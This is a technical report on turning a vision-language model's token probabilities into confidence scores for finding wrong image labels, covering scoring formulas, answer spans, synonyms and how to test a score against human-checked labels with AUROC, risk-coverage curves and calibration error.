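# Using token probabilities to find wrong labels from vision-language models

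## How a vision-language model produces a label and its probabilities

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and writes text as output. To label an image, people give the model the image and a question such as "What object is this?", and it writes an answer such as "bus" or "fire hydrant". The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token it writes. Averaging these probabilities over the answer takes almost no extra computation and may show which labels are wrong, depending on what the probabilities measure.

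Some papers also use "vision-language model" for systems such as CLIP, which score how well a caption fits an image. These systems do not generate text, so they do not produce token probabilities.

### From image to text

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book, divides the typical vision-language model into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. The encoder usually cuts the image into square patches, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Further layers mix information between patches, so that the numbers for a patch of yellow metal also reflect the wheels next to it.

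The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a family of models from Alibaba in which a small network merges each two-by-two block of image features into one "visual token", a vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors. A square image 448 pixels wide, cut into 16-pixel patches, would yield 784 patches and then 196 visual tokens. The language model reads these together with the tokens of the prompt. Other designs feed the image into the middle layers of the language model, but the last step is the same in all of them.

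That last step starts from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands of tokens or more. As Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out, the network compresses everything it has read so far into one vector, and each token in the vocabulary has a vector of its own. The inner product of the two is the token's score, or logit. Scores can be any real number, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

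p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the score of token v, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a token's probability depends only on the differences between its score and the scores of the other tokens.

Many systems divide the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. Suppose that only three tokens have scores worth counting:

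| Token | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | At 0.5 | At 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bus | 5 | 0.867 | 0.982 | 0.665 |
| truck | 3 | 0.117 | 0.018 | 0.245 |
| van | 1 | 0.016 | 0.000 | 0.090 |

Changing the temperature never changes the order of the tokens by probability, but it can change the apparent confidence in a label such as "bus" a lot. Anyone who compares token probabilities across systems therefore has to know whether the software recorded them before or after applying the temperature.

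The system then picks a token, a step called decoding. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often after discarding the unlikely ones. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. The system appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again to pick the next one, until it picks a special token that marks the end.

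Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable label, as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Tokens*, their survey of decoding methods. Suppose "street" has probability 0.40 as the first token and "bus" has 0.35. Greedy decoding picks "street". If the most probable next token is "sign", at 0.5, the label "street sign" has probability 0.20. If "bus" would have ended the answer with probability 0.95, the label "bus" had a higher probability, 0.33.

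People who label images often want an answer from a fixed list. One way to get it is grammar-constrained decoding, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) includes among the standard options. The software rules out every token that would break a required format, so the permitted tokens share all of the probability. If the right label is missing from the list, a wrong label may get a high probability only because the other listed labels fit even less well.

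### What a token's probability depends on

Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026), in *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, write the probability of the token at position k as, in slightly simplified notation,

p(tₖ | image, prompt, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

A model's token probabilities depend on the preceding text as well as the image. One study gives the example of a picture of a blue orange. Asked what colour the orange is, a model may confidently answer "orange" because text usually describes oranges that way. To see how much the image contributes, the researchers ran several models with and without it on OKVQA, a set of questions about pictures that also require outside knowledge, and compared the models' internal vectors. On average, removing the image shifted those vectors more for correct, confident answers than for wrong or uncertain ones.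 This is encouraging for using probabilities to find errors, but because the result is an average, there may still be many confident wrong answers that rely little on the image.

The labels also depend on the prompt's wording. In *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?*, Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-VL list the objects in photographs. When the prompt was an open question, the 8-billion-parameter version gave labels such as "van" and "banner", which were not strictly wrong but were not among the dataset's categories. When the prompt listed candidate labels, the model found most of the objects but also added some that were not there. Asking a separate yes-or-no question for each category reduced these false additions, but the model missed more objects. Replacing "Is there a bus in this image?" with an instruction to examine the image carefully and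 decide improved the labels in every setting they tried.

One street scene in the study shows how earlier tokens affect later ones. Given the candidate list, the model wrote "person, car, traffic light" and several more labels, including "bus", although there was no bus. Xie and colleagues attribute this to co-occurrence, meaning that the model relies on which words tend to appear together when the visual evidence is weak. Their explanation is plausible, although they did not isolate it in a separate experiment. Earlier tokens also affect later ones within a single label. Once a model has written "fire", the token "hydrant" will probably have a probability near 1, and most of that certainty comes from English usage.

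### Two meanings of "mislabelled"

In writing about image datasets, a "mislabelled" image is usually one whose reference label is wrong. The reference label, which normally comes from people, is the label a prediction is judged against. This report examines token probabilities as a way to find mislabelled predictions, which are labels from the model that are wrong for the image. Any test of this method has to use reference labels, so a correct prediction can be counted as wrong when the reference label is wrong.

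Such errors are common. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, checked the labels of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, against two human relabellings. The original labels are wrong for 11.1% of images according to one relabelling and 15.7% according to the other, and the two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. Wrong labels are especially common among images that models misclassify. Of the images that all 66 conventional classifiers in the main comparison got wrong, 61% had a wrong reference label. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object, which is what a builder of hard tests would want. Label errors also affect benchmarks for vision-language models. An audit in *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) estimates that nearly one in ten questions in POPE, which asks whether an object is present in an image,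 has a wrong or ambiguous label.

Correcting the reference labels can change a model's measured accuracy considerably. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled the images of 625 ImageNet classes and rescored the same predictions. The accuracy of PaliGemma 2, a vision-language model from Google, rose from 37.1% to 47.9%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 76.4% to 82.4%. The best conventional classifier, trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed at about 90%.

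Not all of that gain comes from corrected errors. The new labels allow several answers per image, and a prediction counts as correct if it matches any of them. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) cautions that such scores are not directly comparable with the old single-label scores. Kisel and colleagues also count every prediction as correct on the 4.3% of images that have no valid label.

Their study also found that strict matching can count a good label as wrong. When they gave models the full list of 1,000 classes, some answers fell outside the list, and strict matching marked all of these as errors. Mapping each of these answers to the class name closest in meaning raised the accuracy of one model, LLaVA-OneVision, from 43.4% to 52.7% on the original labels. Without this step, a test of the confidence score would count some good answers as errors that the score failed to flag.

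### Why people want a warning signal

Xie and colleagues estimate that labelling with a vision-language model can cost as little as a thousandth of what human labelling costs, with most of the money going to computing time. They put the quality of the model's labels at about 50% to 80% of human performance. The comparison treats the datasets' own reference labels as the human labels, so human performance is 100% by definition, even where those labels are wrong.

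The details are more useful than the headline. Precision is the share of the model's labels that match the reference, and recall is the share of reference labels that the model found. These are the results in percent for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on COCO, which has 80 mostly common categories, and on a filtered version of Objects365 with 251 categories, many of them rare or ambiguous:

| Method | COCO precision | COCO recall | Objects365 precision | Objects365 recall |
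|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate list in the prompt | 65.6 | 94.8 | 39.5 | 85.4 |
| One yes-or-no question per category | 75.8 | 91.7 | 45.6 | 79.6 |
| TagLLM | 83.9 | 88.8 | 63.4 | 70.8 |

TagLLM, the study's own method, draws up candidate labels with lists and then checks each with a yes-or-no question. Even so, more than a third of its labels on Objects365 disagree with the reference. The training part of that dataset has 104,395 images with about 6.3 reference labels each, so at these rates the method would produce roughly 735,000 labels, of which about 270,000 would disagree with the reference. The number actually wrong is probably lower, because classifiers trained on machine labels beat those trained on human labels in some categories, which Xie and colleagues attribute to human error in Objects365.

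These errors hardly matter for some purposes. A classifier trained on TagLLM's labels for COCO, made with a larger Qwen3-VL, scored 82.8 out of 100, compared with 83.3 for one trained on the human labels. But someone who needs individual labels to be right, such as for a searchable archive, has to find the wrong ones, and having people check all 735,000 would cancel the saving from automatic labeling. If a score ranked most of the wrong labels near the bottom, people could check only that part of the ranking.

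### Probable text and true labels

A token's probability measures how expected that piece of text is, given the image, the prompt and the text so far, rather than the chance that the label is true. Aboulalaâ traces the difference to training, which adjusts the network to give high probability to the text in its training data. High probability therefore means "typical, not correct", because the training objective doesn't include whether the text matches the world.

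Training for current models can also depend on whether their answers are correct. After the text-fitting stage, for example, the Qwen Team trained Qwen3-VL further with rewards for correct answers on tasks that include counting objects and reading clocks. These rewards push the model towards right answers, but they don't push it to be right 80% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 0.8.

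There is still reason to expect some connection between a label's probability and whether it is correct. People who write about a picture of a bus mostly call it a bus, so for ordinary images the typical text tends to be true. When the typical text and the true text differ, the model can give a high probability to a wrong label or a low probability to a correct one.

A true label can have a low probability because other wordings compete with it. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition* and gave the example of "computer" and "PC", which split the probability of one concept. Suppose a model gives "sofa" 0.50 and "couch" 0.45 for one photograph, and gives "bus" 0.60 for a photograph of a truck. The correct "sofa" then looks less certain than the wrong "bus", although the two correct words together have a probability of 0.95. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022)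 pointed out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that token probabilities express uncertainty about which words come next, whereas a person who says that a vaccine will probably work is unsure about the vaccine.

A false label can have a high probability because the text before it makes it the natural continuation. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) describes this for mathematics questions, where a wrong line of reasoning can make a wrong final answer very likely.

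Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, tested how well a language model's token probabilities separate true from false factual statements, without images. They computed several standard scores from these probabilities for statements on six topics in eight languages. They evaluated each score by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores as more credible than a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Depending on the score, the AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.73 in English and between 0.52 and 0.58 in Thai. A statement's probability also depends on how common its words are and on its form, whether or not it is true. To cancel part of that influence, Srey and colleagues compared the same statement's probability after a cue for true statements and after a cue for false ones, which raised the English AUROC to 0.78.

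These results apply only partly to image labels, because the statements came from a dataset rather than from the model, and whole sentences can vary more in wording than a label of one or two words. Still, the results rule out treating a token probability as a probability of truth without testing it on labels whose correctness is known.

Two other signals don't require reading the token probabilities directly. Verbalized confidence is the confidence level the model states in words or numbers when asked, such as "90%". Answer agreement is the share of repeatedly sampled answers that match the most common one.

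## Turning token probabilities into one score for an answer

Most labels take more than one token, so ranking them by confidence requires combining each label's token probabilities into one number. Researchers use many formulas for this, and the same label can look fairly reliable under one and doubtful under another.

Suppose a vision-language model receives a photograph and writes "red panda", with one token per word. For the first token, it gives "red" a probability of 0.55, "raccoon" 0.40 and "lesser" 0.05 (the red panda is also called the lesser panda). After "red", it gives "panda" 0.99 and "fox" 0.01. For simplicity, all other tokens have a probability of zero. Almost all of the uncertainty is between red panda and raccoon, and it arises at the first token.

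### The formulas and what they reward

In the formulas below, n is the number of tokens in the answer, pₖ is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote at position k, and pₖ(v) is the probability it gave to any token v at that position. Logarithms are natural, so entropy is measured in nats.

| Score | Formula | "red panda" | A higher value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | (1/n) Σ pₖ | 0.770 | more confidence |
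| Mean highest probability | (1/n) Σ max pₖ(v) | 0.770 | more confidence |
| Mean margin | (1/n) Σ (highest pₖ(v) − second-highest pₖ(v)) | 0.565 | more confidence |
| Mean log-probability | (1/n) Σ log pₖ | −0.304 | more confidence |
| Perplexity | exp(−(1/n) Σ log pₖ) | 1.355 | less confidence |
| Sequence probability | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ | 0.545 | more confidence |
| Mean token entropy | −(1/n) Σₖ Σᵥ pₖ(v) log pₖ(v) | 0.451 | less confidence |
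| Mean Gini impurity | (1/n) Σₖ (1 − Σᵥ pₖ(v)²) | 0.277 | less confidence |
| Worst token | min pₖ | 0.550 | more confidence |

Mean token probability is the easiest score to explain, but averaging can hide one very improbable token. An answer with token probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has the same mean as one with 0.5 and 0.5, although sampling would produce the first about once in a hundred tries and the second once in four.

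The mean highest probability uses the most probable token at each position, whether or not the model wrote it. This makes no difference under greedy decoding, but it can under sampling. If the model had drawn "raccoon", the written token would have a probability of 0.40, but the highest probability would still be 0.55. The probabilities of the written tokens are therefore the better choice for sampled labels. Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision–Language Models for Perception in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software*, used the highest probability to study how four models find rubbish in underwater photographs. They set the temperature to zero, so the two scores were the same.

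The margin rewards a clear lead over the runner-up and ignores the rest of the distribution. Entropy and Gini impurity take in all of it. Gini impurity has a simple meaning: it is the chance that two tokens drawn independently from the distribution would differ. These scores can disagree about which of two tokens is more certain, even when the highest probability is the same:

| Token probabilities | Highest | Margin | Entropy | Gini impurity |
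|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 and ten tokens at 0.045 each | 0.55 | 0.51 | 1.72 | 0.68 |

The token with ten weak alternatives is safer than the token with one close runner-up by margin, but riskier by entropy or Gini impurity. Which is right depends on what the alternatives are. A close runner-up is worrying if it names another animal. The ten weak alternatives may name ten other animals, or they may be ten ways to begin the same answer.

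Low-probability tokens lower an answer's mean log-probability much more than its mean probability. Perplexity is mean log-probability on another scale, so these two measures always rank answers in the same order. A perplexity of 1.355 means that the model was about as uncertain, on average, as if it had chosen among 1.355 equally probable tokens.

Sequence probability is the chance that sampling at temperature 1 would produce exactly these tokens in this order. It is the score closest to "the probability that the model gives to this label". Its main drawback is that it shrinks as answers get longer (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026, *The Cost of Reasoning*).

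The abbreviation "MSP" has two meanings. Yousaf and colleagues use it for "max softmax probability", which is the mean highest probability in the table. Welch and colleagues use it for "maximum sequence probability". For "red panda" the first is 0.77 and the second is 0.54, so a threshold from one paper can't be applied to the other paper's score. Giving the formula is safer than using the abbreviation. The word "maximum" is also misleading for sequence probability, because the formula scores the answer the model wrote, and greedy decoding does not always find the most probable answer.

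The score also depends on whether the formula uses the probabilities of the model's own answer or those of the reference label. In *UncertaintyZoo*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) present a toolkit of 29 uncertainty scores. They describe mean probability, mean log-probability and perplexity as measures of how well a model's probabilities fit the reference labels. Such scores cannot find errors in unlabelled data, because they require the right answer. The use of reference labels may also explain an odd result in their test of CodeBERT, which they trained to classify program code as vulnerable or not. The absolute correlation with correctness was 0.95 for mean probability but only 0.11 for the highest class probability. The two scores should be identical when a model outputs a single class and both scores use the model's own prediction.

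For short, clean answers, the choice of formula seems to matter little. Welch and colleagues compared three scores for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL when it answered without reasoning first. They used the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much rejecting the least confident answers lowers the error rate, where 0 is random rejection and 1 is perfect rejection. On photographs of cat and dog breeds, the ratio was 0.710 for sequence probability, 0.711 for perplexity and 0.735 for mean entropy. On OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, the ratios were 0.525, 0.498 and 0.510 respectively. On MMMU-Pro-Vision, sequence probability and perplexity gave identical results, presumably because the answers are single letters and the two scores always rank one-token answers in the same order.

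### Scoring only the tokens that state the label

The choice of tokens to score can matter far more than the choice of formula. Suppose the same model writes "red panda" in a fixed format whose heading, quotation marks and brackets add eight tokens. Each added token has a probability of 0.999, and one alternative has the remaining 0.001.

| Score | Label only | With eight formatting tokens |
|---|---|---|
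| Mean token probability | 0.770 | 0.953 |
| Mean margin | 0.565 | 0.911 |
| Perplexity | 1.355 | 1.064 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.451 | 0.096 |
| Mean Gini impurity | 0.277 | 0.057 |
| Sequence probability | 0.545 | 0.540 |
| Worst token | 0.550 | 0.550 |

The uncertainty about the animal is the same as before, but every averaged score now makes the label look much more likely to be correct. If all answers had the same length and formatting, this would shift the scores without changing their order. In practice, only some answers include an explanation or a longer heading, so the ranking partly reflects how much extra text the model wrote.

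The remedy is to score only the answer span, the tokens that state the label, and leave out formatting, explanation and reasoning. Yousaf and colleagues instead averaged over every token of the reply. Their prompt asked for all visible animals, vegetation, objects and trash, each under its own heading and with counts, so the score for a photograph includes tokens for headings and numbers as well as for "fish" or "plastic bottle".

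The study's results by class are consistent with dilution. For InstructBLIP, one of the four models, the mean highest probability was between 0.74 and 0.78 for every class, but the quality of its labels varied much more. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.87 for objects, 0.76 for trash, 0.28 for animals and 0.17 for vegetation. However, a model that was equally confident about all four classes would produce the same pattern, and the study does not distinguish between the two explanations.

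*VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested mean entropy on short and long answers from four vision-language models. Its average AUROC was 0.78 on the yes-or-no questions in POPE and 0.57 on captions for COCO photographs. Part of this gap is probably because most words in a caption have little to do with whether one particular object is present, although the tasks differ in other ways too.

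Mean probability reached only 0.64 on POPE, which is surprising because entropy and the highest probability would have ranked the answers identically if the scores had covered one token, with all of its probability on "yes" and "no". The difference between mean probability and entropy probably comes from extra tokens or from probability on other wordings.

The simplest way to separate the answer's tokens from other text is to ask the model for only the label. In *Certain but not Probable*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) compared two language models' token probabilities with the true probabilities of coin flips, dice rolls and similar events. They ended every prompt with "Respond only with the result", because any other text a model writes affects the probabilities of the tokens after it.

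When a task needs more text than that, software can pick out the label afterwards. Welch and colleagues had their models state the final answer in a standard form and scored only that part. This keeps the reasoning text out of the average, but the reasoning still influences the answer's probabilities. The software should match the label to tokens by character position, since a token can combine a quotation mark with the start of a word, and a name such as "raccoon" may take several tokens.

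*Simple Token-Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness* (Petryk, Darrell and colleagues, 2023) leaves out the token that marks the end of the text because its probability is often less reliable than those of earlier tokens. It can be worth keeping for sequence probability, though, because without it the product is the probability that the answer begins with "red panda", which includes longer answers such as "red panda cub".

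### Average or worst token

Formatting did not change the lowest token probability in the example, which is one reason to score an answer by that probability instead of the average across its tokens. Two older studies tested both approaches.

Petryk and colleagues gave OFA, a captioning model that is small by current standards, an image and a caption and read off the probability of each token in the caption. Their hardest test was Winoground, which has 400 examples. Each has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "a mug in grass" and "grass in a mug". Averaging the token probabilities over the whole caption matched both captions to the right images in 27% of examples, barely above the 25% expected from random guessing. A matching score that the model had learned in training did so in 10%. The average may still carry some information, because an example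 counts as a failure whenever the same image scores higher for both captions, even if its lead is smaller for the caption that does not fit it.

Averaging over the tokens of a single word worked better than the learned matching score in a test by Petryk and colleagues. They used about 6,500 examples from SVO-Probes, each with one caption and two images that differ only in the action. When they averaged over the verb's tokens, the right image scored higher in 89% of cases, against 81% for the matching score. This supports scoring only the words in question, but it is not a clean test of that idea because it did not include a whole-caption average for comparison.

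They used the lowest-scoring token in an object's name to find objects that a caption mentions but the image does not contain. On validation data, this minimum did better than the average over the name's tokens. They then had OFA write 25 candidate captions per image and chose the most probable one in which every object's score passed a threshold. This reduced the share of captions with an absent object from 2.8% to 1.8%.

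In the appendix to the published paper, Petryk, Whitehead and colleagues (2024) also compared token probability with entropy for this task. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is larger when a score ranks real objects above absent ones, was 99.07% for probability and 99.00% for entropy. The gap is tiny, but the available range is also small, because 98.3% of the objects were correct and even a useless score would reach about that figure.

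The strongest evidence for the worst token comes from text without images. Wang and Mueller (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors in Token Classification Data*, looked for human errors in CoNLL-2003, a collection of news sentences in which every word has a label such as person, place or organisation. A trained model gave a probability to each existing label, and the researchers compared 11 ways of turning these into a score for the sentence. They also used the area under the precision-recall curve, here for ranking sentences with errors above the others. These are the results for three of the methods, with two models called BERT and XLM:

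| Method | BERT | XLM | BERT with finer categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.302 | 0.335 | 0.257 |
| Product | 0.379 | 0.356 | 0.373 |
| Worst token | 0.436 | 0.402 | 0.424 |

The lowest token score also worked better than the average when Wang and Mueller replaced the probabilities with margins or an entropy-based score. But their task suits the lowest score unusually well, because each word has its own label and a sentence counts as wrong if any label is wrong. High scores on most words therefore don't show that the rest are labeled correctly. In a vision-language model's answer, by contrast, several tokens can form one label, as the two tokens in "red panda" do.

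A newer comparison on vision-language models found no clear winner between the mean and the highest token entropy. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) computed both for five models that answered questions about photographs from A-OKVQA. The mean had a higher AUROC than the highest entropy for three models and a lower one for two, and the difference was never more than 0.03. On OK-VQA, the mean did slightly better for Gemma 3 and LLaVA-NeXT and slightly worse for Qwen3-VL. Small differences would be expected if most answers are short, because averaging over a few tokens dilutes a high entropy less.

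Worst-token scoring can also give a correct label a low score because of its wording. If the model writes "a red panda", the token "a" may have a low probability only because the answer could just as well have begun with "the" or "red". Worst-token scores, like averages, therefore need an answer span that contains only the label.

With a clean span, sequence probability is a reasonable compromise for labels of a few words, because one low probability pulls it down and tokens with probabilities near 1 barely affect it. Hoche and colleagues propose a more elaborate method, which weights each token by how much it relies on the image.

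### Labels of different lengths

Sequence probability has a reputation for penalising long answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a one-token answer scores 0.9 and a five-token answer scores 0.59, while the mean is 0.9 for both. The complaint is fair for descriptions, where each word is a new choice. It is less fair for names, where the first token or two usually settle the rest. Here is the same first-token doubt in names of three lengths:

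| Token probabilities | Mean | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.55, 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 0.55, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.53 |

For names like these, the mean is the score that depends on length. A long species name can look more likely to be correct than "cat" merely because its later tokens are easy to predict. Perplexity has the same problem because it also averages over tokens. If a collection mixes short and long labels, it helps to store each label's token count with its score, to check whether the ranking mostly sorts labels by length.

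### Several labels in one answer

An answer such as "person, car, bus" contains three labels, each of which can be right or wrong. Suppose their probabilities are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.60. The mean of 0.84 looks acceptable, while the product of 0.56 looks doubtful but does not show which label to check. Scoring each label separately, over its own span, shows that it is "bus".

Lists create a further problem because the model has to pick an order. If a photograph shows both a car and a bus, "car" may have a probability of only 0.5 after "person", since "bus" would be an equally correct continuation. The low score then reflects doubt about which label comes next rather than about whether the photograph shows a car. Earlier labels also change the probabilities of later ones, which may be why Qwen3-VL added a bus to a street scene that had none.

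Asking a separate yes-or-no question for each category avoids the ordering problem but requires many more questions. It also gives a probability for an object when the model answers "no". In a free list, an object that the model missed has no tokens and therefore no score. Yousaf and colleagues partly dealt with this by prompting their models to write "None" under a heading if the category was definitely absent.

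### Synonyms that split the probability

In the earlier example of competing synonyms, "sofa" had a probability of 0.50 and "couch" 0.45. If the remaining 0.05 is on "bed", the entropy is 0.86 nats, and the uncertainty is mostly about wording. The first token of "red panda" has almost the same entropy, 0.85 nats, although the uncertainty in that case is about which animal it is.

Adding the probabilities of synonyms before computing the score separates the two cases. "Sofa or couch" has a combined probability of 0.95, and the entropy falls to 0.20 nats. For the red panda, "lesser panda" adds at most 0.05, which raises the total from 0.54 to at most about 0.59, so most of the uncertainty remains.

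There are several ways to do this:

- **One name per category.** The prompt can list the permitted labels with a single name for each. This prevents most of the splitting, although a closed list can inflate the probability of a wrong label.
- **A synonym table.** Software can add up the probabilities of all names for a category afterwards. This is easy if each name is a single token. For "lesser panda" it takes another run of the model, because the model computed the probability of "panda" after "red" and never after "lesser".
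- **A second model.** Hoche and colleagues tested a method called claim-conditioned probability, in which a language model judges whether each alternative token would keep the meaning of the answer or contradict it. The score is the probability of the alternatives that keep the meaning, divided by the probability of those that keep it or contradict it.

The second model used in claim-conditioned probability did not help much. On four sets of questions about images, the method had an average AUROC between 0.62 and 0.64, compared with 0.61 to 0.65 for plain token entropy, and it took more than three times as long per answer. For a fixed set of categories, a synonym table is probably a better use of effort.

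Someone still has to decide what counts as a synonym. "Car" and "vehicle" may be interchangeable in a rough search index but not in a traffic survey.

Scores that compare repeated answers have the same problem. Some measure the average distance in meaning between answers. Ta and colleagues point out that such a score can be above zero even when all the answers mean the same thing, because the software places different wordings at slightly different points. Their method groups the answers by meaning, then measures the distance between groups.

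### When an interface returns only the top few tokens

Commercial interfaces may return probabilities for only the most probable tokens at each position. OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the top 20 when Toney-Wails and Wails ran their experiments. Those are enough to compute the margin. Mean probability, sequence probability and the worst token's probability require only the probability of each token the model wrote. Entropy, however, requires probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

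Toney-Wails and Wails assign all of the missing probability to one extra token called "other". They note that the resulting entropy is probably still slightly too low. The size of the error follows from the definition of entropy. If r is the missing probability, then

true entropy = entropy with "other" + r × (entropy among the missing tokens)

The entropy among the missing tokens is at most the logarithm of their number, which it reaches when they are all equally probable. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, this maximum is about 11.9 nats. If r is 0.001, the error is therefore at most 0.012 nats, which hardly matters. If r is 0.05, the error could reach 0.6 nats, but in a more realistic case, with the missing 0.05 spread evenly over 50 tokens, it is 0.2 nats.

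The error tends to be largest for answers whose probability is spread over many tokens, which are among the answers that most need checking. Gini impurity is much less sensitive to the missing tokens because it uses squared probabilities. Leaving them out changes it by at most r², or 0.0025 when r is 0.05.

Mean token entropy has another limit, which a longer list of tokens would not remove. It is not the entropy over possible labels. Suppose that "raccoon" always ends the answer and that "panda" always follows "lesser". The model could then give four answers:

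| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| red panda | 0.5445 |
| raccoon | 0.4000 |
| lesser panda | 0.0500 |
| red fox | 0.0055 |

The entropy over these four answers is 0.88 nats, almost twice the mean token entropy of 0.45. Computing the entropy over answers requires the probabilities along every possible path but, as Toney-Wails and Wails point out, interfaces return them only for the path the model took.

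An entropy threshold only works for scores in the same unit. Toney-Wails and Wails use base-2 logarithms, which give entropy in bits. The mean entropy of "red panda" is 0.45 nats, or 0.65 bits.

### A short procedure

1. Ask for the label alone, if possible with one agreed name per category, and use greedy decoding. Record the temperature and whether the software reports probabilities from before or after applying it.
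2. For every token, save its text, its log-probability and as many alternatives as the interface returns.
3. Mark the answer span of each label separately. Leave out headings, punctuation, articles, counts, explanations and reasoning.
4. Add together the probabilities of names that mean the same thing for the task.
5. Compute the sequence probability, the mean token probability and the worst-token probability of each label. Add mean entropy if the missing probability is small. All of these come from the saved numbers, without running the model again.
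6. Reverse the sign of entropy and perplexity, so that a higher score always means more confidence, and store the number of tokens with each score.
7. Read some of the labels with the lowest scores, and some for which the mean and the worst token disagree most. If the low probability comes from an article, a bracket or a synonym, correct the span or the synonym table and compute the scores again.

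## Testing the score on checked labels and setting a review threshold

A score becomes useful for finding errors once someone has compared it with labels that people have checked. The test has six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the images that the model has labelled, and split it at random into two parts.
2. Have people decide whether each label is right for its image, without showing them the score.
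3. Compute the score for the sample exactly as for the rest of the collection.
4. On the first part, measure how well the score ranks right labels above wrong ones.
5. Choose a review threshold, which is the score below which a label goes to a person.
6. On the second part, count the wrong labels that score above the threshold.

The sample should come from the collection itself. A public benchmark may have other classes, cleaner photographs and a different error rate, and a hand-picked set of difficult images will almost certainly have more errors than the rest of the collection.

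### Five measures on five labels

Suppose the sample has only five labels:

| Label | Score | Checked result |
|---|---|---|
| bus | 0.95 | right |
| dog | 0.90 | right |
| truck | 0.80 | wrong |
| sofa | 0.70 | right |
| fox | 0.40 | wrong |

**AUROC** is the fraction of pairs of one right and one wrong label in which the right label has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Three right and two wrong labels make six pairs. The right label scores higher in all but one, where "sofa" scores below "truck", so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

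**Spearman correlation with correctness** replaces the scores with their ranks and correlates these with the checked results. Here it is 0.58, but even a perfect ranking of the five labels would give only 0.87. In a large sample, the highest possible value is √(3w(1 − w)), where w is the share of wrong labels. If 10% are wrong, the maximum is only 0.52, so Spearman values from datasets with different error rates are not comparable.

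**The risk-coverage curve** plots risk, the share of accepted labels that are wrong, against coverage, the share of all labels that are accepted. Coverage falls as people drop labels, starting with the lowest-scoring.

| Coverage | Wrong labels accepted | Risk | Risk with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 40% | 40% |
| 80% | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 60% | 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 40% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
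| 20% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Risk rises between 80% and 60% coverage because the next label removed, "sofa", was correct. The last column is the benchmark that *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses to judge a score. Even a perfect ranking includes errors once coverage exceeds the model's accuracy.

**The prediction rejection ratio** condenses the curve into one number. Random rejection would leave the risk at 40% on average at every coverage level. The score's risk is lower than that by 0, 15, 7, 40 and 40 points in the five rows, a total of 102. The perfect ranking's total is 135, so the ratio is 102/135, or 0.75. Welch and colleagues prefer this measure because it depends little on the model's accuracy. They also report the area under a different curve, which shows accepted errors as a share of all labels instead of accepted labels.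 That area improves when the model makes fewer mistakes, even if its score ranks them no better.

**Expected calibration error** measures how closely scores match accuracy within groups of labels with similar scores, regardless of ranking. The top three labels have an average score of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.67, a gap of 0.22. The bottom two have an average of 0.55 and an accuracy of 0.50, a gap of 0.05. Weighting the gaps by group size gives 0.15. Entropy and perplexity can exceed 1, so they need to be converted to a scale from 0 to 1 first, as *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) does. The result depends partly on the conversion.

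### Good calibration without any power to find errors

Suppose a model labels 1,000 images, gets 900 right and gives every label a score of 0.90. Its confidence equals its accuracy, so its calibration error is zero. But every right label ties with every wrong one, and the AUROC is 0.5. Choosing the 200 lowest-scoring labels for review therefore amounts to choosing 200 at random, which would find about 20 of the 100 errors. If the scores instead varied between 0.89 and 0.91 for reasons unrelated to correctness, the calibration error would stay close to zero and the review would still find about 20 errors.

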